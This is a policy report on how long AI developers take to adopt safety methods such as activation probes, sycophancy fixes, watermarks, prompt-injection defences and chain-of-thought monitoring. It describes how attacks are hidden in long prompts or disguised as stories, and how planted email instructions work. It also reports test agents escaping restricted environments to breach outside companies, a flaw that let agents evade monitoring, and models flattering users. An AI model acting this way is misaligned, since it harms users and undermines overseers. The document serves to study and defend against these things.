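Averaging fails when an attacker hides a short request in a long document. Suppose ten harmful tokens score 10 each and the rest score 0. The average is 0.1 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but about 0.0001 in a prompt of 900,000, so a threshold of 0.05 would catch only the shorter prompt. One of Google's solutions was to average over windows of ten tokens and use the highest result, which would be 10 in both prompts.

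The researchers tested the probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. They put some of the requests into huge prompts full of computer code and had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise others as stories. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model acting as the classifier:

| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
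|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe that uses the highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Google's selected window probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The moving-average probe came from work published in 2025. A company that copied it unchanged would have caught nearly all the attacks in long prompts, but also flagged more than one in eight harmless prompts. At least the time Google spent on redesign would therefore count as a technical delay, not a commercial one as critics claim. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but it raised the training cost 22-fold.

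Google's selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models, but its overall error rate was somewhat higher than Flash's. Sending the 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain to Flash brought the error rate below that of either one alone, although the margins of error were wide. The probe still missed more than two in five disguised attacks, so deployment didn't mean the researchers had solved the problem.

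The lag depends heavily on which work the count starts from. Kramár and colleagues trace linear probes to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, which gives a lag of more than nine years, but that paper used probes to study how neural networks work, not to stop misuse. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) dates early classifiers for true and false statements in language models to 2023, which gives a lag of two to three years. The lag was at most a year from the 2025 studies of probes against misuse, and this is probably the fairest figure for a mitigation.

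Some technical obstacles remain. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) report in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* that probes can still fail on inputs unlike their training data, which limits their use in real settings. To detect deception, developers also need probes that can distinguish it from harmless role-play.

Google's deployment also complicates the safety report's finding that interpretability has seen little use in products. The Singapore Consensus, published five months after that report, cites the Gemini work as an example of interpretability at runtime, but the safety report lists monitors of internal computation separately from interpretability tools. So whether interpretability has reached products depends partly on whether a simple probe counts as interpretability.

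### The lags side by side

Here each lag starts from the earliest date, even where that is too harsh on developers:

| Method | First described | First convincing test | First disclosed product use | Default at most developers | Deployment lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | September 2020 | January 2022 | July 2023 | 55 months |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | December 2022 | March 2023 | Unknown | 3 months |
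| Deliberative alignment | September 2024 | December 2024 | September 2024 | Unknown | 0 months |
| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | January 2025 | May 2025 | Unknown | 4 months |
| Probes on internal activations | October 2016 | 2025 | By January 2026 | Unknown | Up to 111 months |

The five methods took an average of about 35 months to go from publication to users. If the count for the two slow methods starts at their first convincing test instead, their lags fall to 16 months and at most 12, and the average for all five falls to 7 months or less. A critic and a company could therefore agree on every date and still cite averages that differ fivefold. The median is 4 months either way, but five chosen cases can't show that 4 months is typical.

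Of the five methods, only learning from human feedback has a usable date for when it became the default. The other four may have spread, but companies disclose too little to tell. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic both publish written rules for their models, but that doesn't show whether they train on those rules in the same way.

Four of the five methods came at least partly from developers' own researchers. The exception, probes, took the longest to reach users, but there would be a one-in-five chance of that even if origin made no difference. Learning from human feedback was slow even though OpenAI helped invent it, so methods developed in-house don't always reach users quickly.

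The comparison also favours companies because it measures the delay from publication. A university group usually publishes as soon as it has a result, while a company can work on a method privately for two years and publish when the product is ready. A fair comparison would require knowing when the company's own researchers first got the method to work.

In-house researchers do have advantages. Steen, Le and colleagues write on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that Claude 4 was the first model family the company assessed for alignment during training. The assessment revealed several faults, including the blackmail that Leike also described, and their cause was unclear at first. Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, and the improved model that Leike described followed in September. Outside researchers could have found the blackmail in the finished model, but they could not have examined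 the unfinished model or changed its training data.

Good methods developed outside a company can still reach its models quickly. In May 2023, researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on human choices without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. Meta used it in Llama 3, released 11 months later. The method made an existing training step simpler and cheaper, so Meta had an obvious reason to adopt it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also note that developers of closed models often adopt techniques and mitigations that others first developed on open ones.

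How useful a method is to the product may therefore matter more than where it comes from. Human feedback made GPT-3 easier to use, Constitutional AI reduced the need for human labels, deliberative alignment reduced needless refusals, and probes made monitoring cheaper. Constitutional classifiers fit this explanation least well, because they initially added to costs and screened for requests that few customers make, yet Anthropic deployed them within four months.

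These cases are not enough to answer the question, because all five methods reached products and most helped the company that adopted them. A better test would take every mitigation published at, say, one large conference in 2023, record which ones seemed likely to help paying customers, and follow them all for several years, including those that failed.

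## Which methods waited for years, and why?

To show that companies hold back fixes for commercial reasons, critics need cases in which a method worked but went unused. Three problems researchers had described by the end of 2022 seem to offer such cases. Chatbots flatter their users, readers can't reliably tell a chatbot's writing from a person's, and a chatbot can mistake text it reads for instructions. Developers took years to deal with each problem, but for different reasons.

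### Flattery in the laboratory

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic measured it in December 2022. Among models of up to 52 billion parameters, larger ones repeated users' opinions more often. Training on human feedback didn't reduce this tendency and sometimes strengthened it.

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in Google's PaLM models. They asked the models questions with no correct answer about politics, philosophy and language research. Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters raised agreement with the user by 19.8%, and going to 540 billion raised it by another 10%. Scale made this fault worse, possibly because larger models are better at working out which answer matches the user's opinion.

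Google's models also abandoned correct answers. Nearly all of them rejected sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when nobody had expressed an opinion, but they tended to agree when a user claimed to be a mathematics professor who believed the sum.

Wei and colleagues proposed a simple remedy. They took examples from 17 public datasets, such as a film review with the label "positive", and turned each into a true or false claim. They added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with the claim, and trained the model to give the correct answer either way. They left out claims that the model couldn't already classify correctly, because it can't learn from those that the truth is independent of the user's opinion. Training the largest model took six hours on 512 chips, which would cost about $9,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour.

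After this training, the larger models rejected the false sums almost every time, whatever the user believed, but the smallest model got worse and always accepted them. On matters of opinion, models agreed with the user only 4.7–10% less often.

A developer could still have doubted in August 2023 that the remedy was worth adopting. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and in preliminary trials Wei and colleagues had seen no significant sycophancy in ChatGPT or Google's Bard. That doubt became harder to defend two months later, when Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks. They found four kinds of sycophancy:

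- The assistants praised an argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it.
- They backed down when a user questioned a correct answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- They followed hints. A user's hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer cut accuracy by up to 27%.
- They repeated mistakes. When a user named the wrong poet, they often analysed the poem as that poet's work, although they could name the right one if asked.

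Sharma and colleagues also looked for a cause in 15,000 human comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though people also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but reinforcement learning can amplify a small preference.

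The experiments included a partial remedy. The researchers took the reward model behind Claude 2 and added a request for truthfulness to the conversation before it scored the answers. When they picked the highest-scoring answer from many, the results were more truthful than with the ordinary reward model. By October 2023, developers had a set of tests that anyone could download and two inexpensive remedies to try, though neither remedy had been shown to work in a commercial chatbot.

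### What OpenAI knew before the launch

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

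OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the fault to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May 2025 and describes the training. For the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

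Before the launch, OpenAI had this evidence:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests that could stop a launch | Focused mostly on malicious users |
| Launch test for sycophancy | None |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work had not become part of the launch process. OpenAI launched the model because its figures were good, despite a few testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before launches, and to block a launch over problems such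 as hallucination or deception even when user trials looked good.

That promise came 29 months after Perez's measurements and 19 months after Sharma and colleagues published their tests. Those tests might not have caught everything, since they cover facts, arguments and poems rather than anger or impulsive plans. But they would have cost very little to run, and a model that had learned to please users would probably have praised their poems too freely.

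### An honest mistake under commercial pressure

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models at the Allen Institute for AI, considered the episode an honest mistake. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) argued that a reward based on thumbs-up ratings was easy for the model to exploit, and that OpenAI had made its training more complicated without improving its tests to match. Researchers are used to trusting measurements over impressions, so they launched the model. He also said that the people who train models' behaviour at several companies were not thinking about keeping users hooked. Heavier use of ChatGPT also raises OpenAI's costs. But he acknowledged that many respected people he knew believed the flattery was intentional.

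Strauss and his co-authors replied two days later in the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025). They wrote that even if the mistake was honest, OpenAI had released the update quickly, despite conflicting test results, because it was competing for market share. They also seem to have misread OpenAI as admitting that it saw no need to monitor such behaviour after release. OpenAI was describing a test missing from its launch process, and it did monitor the release, which is how it recognised the problem within three days.

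The two explanations are compatible. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that anyone ordered a flattering model, and the company withdrew it even though the trial users had liked it. But user approval shaped both the training and the decision to launch. The public backlash also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to withdraw the model, so the withdrawal doesn't prove that OpenAI would have put accuracy first without that backlash.

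Lambert was more open to the commercial explanation in a later interview, ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War*. He said OpenAI had broken an old rule of the technology business by training directly on its users' data, and that it was worth asking whether the result had been somewhat intentional. He thought the staff responsible for the model's behaviour clearly didn't want that result, but he didn't know who made the final decision.

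Wei's team worked at Google DeepMind and most of Sharma's at Anthropic, so companies were paying for research on sycophancy. This also complicates the charge that they neglected it. At OpenAI, the gap was between the researchers and the people who approved launches.

### Do people return to a chatbot that flatters them?

If users prefer flattery, a developer that removes it may lose them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested for this preference in two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 participants read about a quarrel and imagined themselves as the person at fault. In the other, 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. In both, some participants got a chatbot that took their side and others got one that didn't.

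People rated the flattering chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. It also made them more certain that they were right. In the live conversations, they were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends than the other group. The flattery also harmed the other person in the quarrel, who had no say in the choice of chatbot.

The experiments probably overstate how much a developer would lose by making its chatbot more honest. In the live study, the researchers compared a chatbot that sided with the user with one instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. A balanced chatbot might have done better than the critical one. The researchers also asked participants whether they intended to return, but didn't count how many did.

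Newer research suggests that people's ratings reward flattery less consistently than Sharma and colleagues' results implied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three collections of human judgements and counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction. In the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, which covers five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

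Who rates the answers seems to affect sycophancy. When a user made an invalid moral claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. Annotators for Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, quoted by Lambert, thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the request also rates the answer, as was the case with ChatGPT's thumbs-up data. A developer could reduce sycophancy by collecting ratings from other people, which costs money but requires no scientific breakthrough.

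Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't automatically prevent flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write marking instructions for values such as "social harmony". Those instructions rewarded a model for avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. For 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to encourage flattery, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests after training for the value and 36.9% after training for its opposite.

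### Sycophancy in 2026

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 commercial and open models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. A developer can therefore nearly eliminate the fault, at least on this test, so competitors with high rates can't easily claim that doing so is technically impossible.

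When the team placed a short profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, so the size of the effect in real products is unknown. After the 2025 withdrawal, OpenAI promised users more personalisation, partly so that they could choose a less flattering chatbot. A stored profile may counteract any benefit of that choice.

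The industry shows little sign of steady progress. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model it covers gave more reasons for the user's view than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. According to *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. In November 2026, Ariane Stürmer of the German broadcaster BR reported that the newest Gemini model still missed Google's own target for balanced answers.

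Developers can also overcorrect. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more often gave "wet blanket" replies, which are needlessly discouraging or moralising. The right balance is technically difficult to find, which better explains why sycophancy persists than why OpenAI had no launch test for it in April 2025.

### A pattern hidden in the choice of words

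A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a program can detect but a reader doesn't notice. In January 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a method for adding one in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a green part and a red part. It then raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model is more likely to choose them.

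If half the vocabulary is green and the program adds 2 to each green token's score, the odds of a green token are multiplied by e², or about 7.4. A model that had no preference between green and red now chooses green 88% of the time. A red token that had a 99% probability is still chosen 93% of the time. The watermark therefore mostly affects choices between tokens that would have worked about equally well.

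To check a text, someone with the key repeats the divisions and counts the green tokens. With G green tokens out of T, the test score is

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

A person who doesn't know the key should choose green tokens about half the time, or about 100 times in a text of 200 tokens. If the program finds 140, z is 40/7.07, or about 5.7. The chance of getting at least that many by accident is less than one in 100 million. The check needs only the text and the key, so it uses very little compute.

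Short texts are much harder to judge. In a text of 20 tokens, 14 green ones are the same 70%, but a person would write at least that many by chance about one time in 17. A teacher who relied on such a result would accuse many innocent students. The signal is also weaker in computer code and lists of facts, because often only one next token makes sense.

### Google released its watermark and OpenAI kept its own

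Google added its version, SynthID-Text, to the Gemini app in May 2024, 16 months after the Maryland paper. SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens and runs a knockout tournament between them. The secret key determines the winner of each match, and the model outputs the token that wins the tournament. In October 2024, Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that it had tested the method on about 20 million Gemini responses. Users gave watermarked and ordinary answers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings at nearly the same rates.

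OpenAI had started earlier. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist working there, described its watermarking project publicly in November 2022. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a tool had been ready for about a year but OpenAI had not released it. According to internal documents described in the report, the tool was 99.9% accurate on sufficiently long texts. In an April 2023 survey by the company, nearly 30% of loyal ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added a watermark and a rival didn't. In a separate worldwide survey, according to the same report, people supported a detection tool by four to one.

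The two surveys covered different interests. A student who hands in ChatGPT's work as their own is worse off if a teacher can detect it. The teacher, the honest students and the future employer benefit, but they may not be the ones paying for ChatGPT. Economists would call this an externality and expect it to delay a fix. Google's trial doesn't refute OpenAI's worry, because it measured whether people liked the answers, not whether they would leave once others could identify those answers as Gemini's.

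OpenAI also gave a technical reason. It said its watermark survived light paraphrasing but was much weaker after translation or rewriting by another model. It also worried that detection would stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. Other objections apply to any developer, because a company can detect only its own watermark, and people who run a freely downloadable model can switch the watermark off. Giving everyone the detector would also let dishonest users check whether their edits have removed the watermark, while restricting access would mean that fewer teachers and editors benefit.

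Because of these limits, a missing watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. The limits are a weaker reason not to release a watermark at all, since Google faced the same ones and released its own. OpenAI risked losing more users, because ChatGPT was far more popular than Gemini. Of the three problems, watermarking offers the clearest evidence of a commercial delay, because the tool worked within known limits and OpenAI knew from a survey that releasing it might drive users away.

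Legislators have since reduced the advantage of waiting. From 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, as far as this is "technically feasible". Providers could dispute what that phrase requires. A later amendment gives systems already on the market some extra months, and the duty doesn't cover tools that only help with standard editing. California's AI Transparency Act also takes effect on 2 August 2026, after a 2025 amendment postponed it from January. It applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users and requires hidden marks in images, video and audio, but not in text such as a student's essay.

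### When a document gives the orders

Simon Willison, a British programmer, named prompt injection in September 2022. It happens when a model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise an email that contains a request to forward private files. The model may comply, even though a person would recognise that the sender has no authority to ask for this.

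The name refers to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending commands and data separately, so the database never runs a customer's entry as a command. But a language model receives its instructions, the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens, and it has to learn which of them to obey.

In April 2024, 19 months after Willison named the problem, OpenAI published a method for teaching models which instructions to prioritize. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Eric Wallace and colleagues rank the application developer's instructions first, the user's second, and text from websites or other tools last. They used examples to train a model to follow a lower-ranking instruction when it fits the higher ones and ignore it when it conflicts with them. OpenAI used the method in GPT-4o mini three months later, in July, so most of the delay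 came from finding a method rather than adopting it.

Training only makes a wrong response less likely. If a model ignores 99% of planted instructions, an attacker who reaches 1,000 users can still expect about ten successes. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had broken 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks, most of them more than 90% of the time. For many of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. A developer that rejected those defences in 2024 would have had a sound technical reason.

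### Separating the plan from the reading

Another approach is to accept that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and to limit the damage that can follow. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published one such design, CaMeL, in March 2025. It divides the work between two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads emails and web pages but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against security rules before every action.

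Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in yesterday's meeting notes. The first model writes a plan with four steps: open the notes, find Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document, and send it. A planted sentence in the notes can't add a fifth step, because the first model never reads the notes. It could still cause the second model to return the wrong address. But the program records that the address came from the notes, so a rule can stop the email or require the user to confirm it.

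This protection has drawbacks. On AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an assistant without the defence, and used nearly three times as many tokens. CaMeL has particular trouble when the plan depends on what the assistant reads, as when a user asks the assistant to do whatever a manager's email requests. Someone also has to write the security rules, and users who see too many requests for confirmation may start approving them without looking. Finally, CaMeL protects the assistant's actions but doesn't prevent a misleading email from producing a misleading summary.

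Products have adopted parts of this approach. In December 2025, Google described defences for Chrome's web-browsing agent. A separate model checks each planned action against the user's goal. It sees only a description of the action, not the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. Google named CaMeL as a partial inspiration. Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use for a task and asks the user before purchases and other sensitive steps. These restrictions reduce the agent's independence and some of its freedom to follow leads across the web. Chrome doesn't offer CaMeL's guarantee, because the model that plans the actions still reads web pages.

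OpenAI chose a blunter restriction for customers at high risk. Lockdown Mode, introduced for some organisations in February 2026, disables certain ChatGPT tools and limits browsing to stored copies of web pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to extract private information, but users can't open live pages. The mode is optional, which suggests that OpenAI expects most customers to prefer the extra abilities to the extra protection.

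The technical explanation is much stronger for prompt injection than for watermarks. Customers who give an assistant access to their email have every reason to want it secure, and no developer has found a complete fix that preserves all the assistant's abilities. Developers made the commercial decision to sell such assistants anyway. OpenAI released its Atlas browser, which includes an agent, in October 2025. Two months later it wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. A company that put reliability first could have waited or launched an agent with fewer powers.

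### Who paid for each delay

| | Sycophancy | Unmarked AI text | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Users, and people they are in conflict with | Mostly outsiders, such as teachers and readers | Users and business customers |
| Who may dislike the fix | Users who enjoy agreement | Users who want to hide that they used AI | Users who want an agent to act freely |
| Did a working fix exist? | Good tests and partial remedies by late 2023 | Yes, for long and mostly unedited text, by 2023 | Only partial ones, from 2024 |
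| Better explanation of the delay | Mixed | Mainly commercial | Mainly technical |

The pattern fits the expectation that companies adopt a fix sooner when it protects paying customers. OpenAI published a method for training models to rank instructions and used it within months, but held back a watermark that would mainly have helped outsiders. Google is an exception, since it released its watermark before any law required it to. Sycophancy doesn't fit neatly either, because the users it harms may also reward it with a thumbs-up.

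The critics' claim that developers leave known fixes unused is therefore well supported for OpenAI's watermark but poorly supported for prompt injection before 2024. For sycophancy, the clearest failure was that OpenAI didn't test for it before launch. It could have done so without slowing its research, buying more chips or making its chatbot less pleasant to use.

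## What makes developers adopt a method sooner?

An incident may make a company adopt a method sooner. OpenAI, for example, promised to test for flattery before launches only after it had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o. Companies' public promises may also speed adoption, as may the law, including lawsuits and the insurance that covers them. Checking whether adoption followed one of these pressures is fairly easy, but it is much harder to tell whether adoption would have happened anyway, since a company may have planned a change long before the incident that seems to have caused it.

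### Reading the reasoning

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" and said it was devoting significantly more compute to monitoring its models' chains of thought.

The method was 16 months old by then. It uses a second model to read the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that this can work far better than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. Their monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it watched, o3-mini. OpenAI announced the results on 10 March 2025 in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*. That December, its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* added tests of how well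 such monitoring works.

OpenAI already monitored some of its own models before the breach. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it concentrated on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, and left out some training runs and other work in which models used tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describe the later steps:

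| Date | What OpenAI reported monitoring | Time since publication |
|---|---|---|
| Before the breach | Mainly internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning | Up to 16 months |
| 18 August 2026 | All reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 months |
| 30 October 2026 | All internal use of its coding agent Codex, and selected external deployments | Almost 20 months |
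| 18 November 2026 | Most internal and external deployments of frontier models | 20 months |

Going by these disclosures, the method took 17 months to come into wide use in OpenAI's training and almost 20 to reach a public product. Both figures could be too high if OpenAI used it earlier without reporting it. They are long for a method that OpenAI's own researchers developed. Because they cover only OpenAI, they don't show how long the method took to spread to other developers.

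OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. The system works in stages. Probes, like those in Gemini, check every token and pass anything suspicious to larger models, which examine the reasoning, tool use and full activity record. If an alert about a critical security boundary can't be dismissed within 30 minutes, staff are expected to pause the work.

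A 20% monitoring overhead raises a company's total compute bill by less than 20%, because it applies only to the inference the company monitors. If a company spends $100 million on inference and monitors $30 million of it, monitoring costs $6 million, or 6% of its inference spending. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its inference it monitors. Anthropic greatly reduced the compute its constitutional classifiers need, probably in large part by checking only a few requests thoroughly. OpenAI's system already works in stages, so it may have less room for a similar saving.

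The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI is paying for the monitoring itself rather than charging customers, while it prepares to go public. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine, but expected the effort's future to depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

### Would OpenAI have done it anyway?

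By late May 2026, OpenAI had the research and a partial monitoring system. An internal team had also seen that models in testing were reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

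About six weeks of internal warnings did not stop the testing, but within five weeks of the breach OpenAI had rebuilt its monitoring and halted part of its training. Because the company and the method were the same in both periods, this is unusually good evidence that the incident sped up adoption. But the breach both harmed another company and became public, so we can't tell from this comparison whether OpenAI responded to the harm or to the attention.

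OpenAI would probably have widened its monitoring eventually. It had been studying wider monitoring for more than a year, and its own rules were about to require stricter controls for its next model, Astra. The breach most likely brought the change forward, but nobody outside the company can estimate by how much.

Some evidence suggests that the new system works. According to The Tribune, in a simulation of the July incident it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' first escape and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself and already knew what had happened, so the result is weak evidence that the system would catch unfamiliar misbehaviour. A real incident in September was a better test. A model found a way onto the internet from an environment meant to be isolated, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing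 the alert three minutes later.

In a pilot review, two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

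### Training stopped twice

In August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety. As OpenAI moved its research to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment work.

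The September incident led to a second pause, this time for the most capable models. It lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which the company repaired before resuming training.

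The two pauses totaled about 25 days. OpenAI could tolerate a delay of that length, and it allowed time to finish work that had not been completed while training continued. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the first pause a positive sign and argued that developers should get as much time as they need to meet a safety standard rather than a fixed delay.

Some of the changes have continued after the pauses ended. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November it reported that it had introduced safety cases, trained frontier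 models without live internet access, and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet the company's standards. By December it had published safety reports for GPT-6.2, and its *How we measure alignment* described using signs of misalignment during training to help decide whether to continue or change a run.

Anthropic responded similarly to its own accidents. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Stopping a dangerous activity is easier than adopting a new method, so this is weaker evidence about adoption than OpenAI's monitoring. Still, two competitors each gave up some speed after an incident,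 though no law required them to.

Incidents are still a poor way to choose which methods to adopt, because they draw attention to failures that are sudden, visible and easy to trace to one company. A chatbot that gives slightly wrong medical advice to thousands of people may do more harm than a break-in, but it won't cause a single event that makes its developer stop training.

### What companies promised the White House

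In July 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and other companies joined later. The commitments included outside testing, research on social risks, and protection of model weights, the numbers that someone would need to steal to run a private model. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

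The scores depend on what companies disclosed. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would get zero, and companies have good reasons to say little about security. The low average for weights therefore shows that outsiders can't check whether companies kept the promise, which is a serious fault, but it doesn't prove that companies broke it. A score from one date also can't show how much of the behaviour the promise caused, since OpenAI, for example, was already using outside testers before it signed.

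At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which describe the severe risks a company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a dangerous level. This promise is easier to check because anyone can read the published frameworks. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with such a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12.

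Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere's the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any competitor on each criterion. Suppose company A scores 60% for its tests and 0% for its audits, and company B the reverse. Each averages 30%, but a company that copied A's tests and B's audits would score 60%. Stelling and colleagues call this the peer ceiling:

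| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and oversight | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

The gap is largest for governance. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits. Auditing is an old practice that needs no new AI research, so technical difficulty doesn't easily explain those scores. The Singapore Consensus described a similar gap between the state of the art and the state of practice, but here a competitor already uses the better practice, or has at least put it in writing.

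The ratings assess only documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes. One of the evaluators, Siméon Campos, is also the lead author of the standard the criteria are based on, so companies could reasonably dispute the criteria. But the peer ceiling depends less on how demanding the standard is, because it compares companies with one another.

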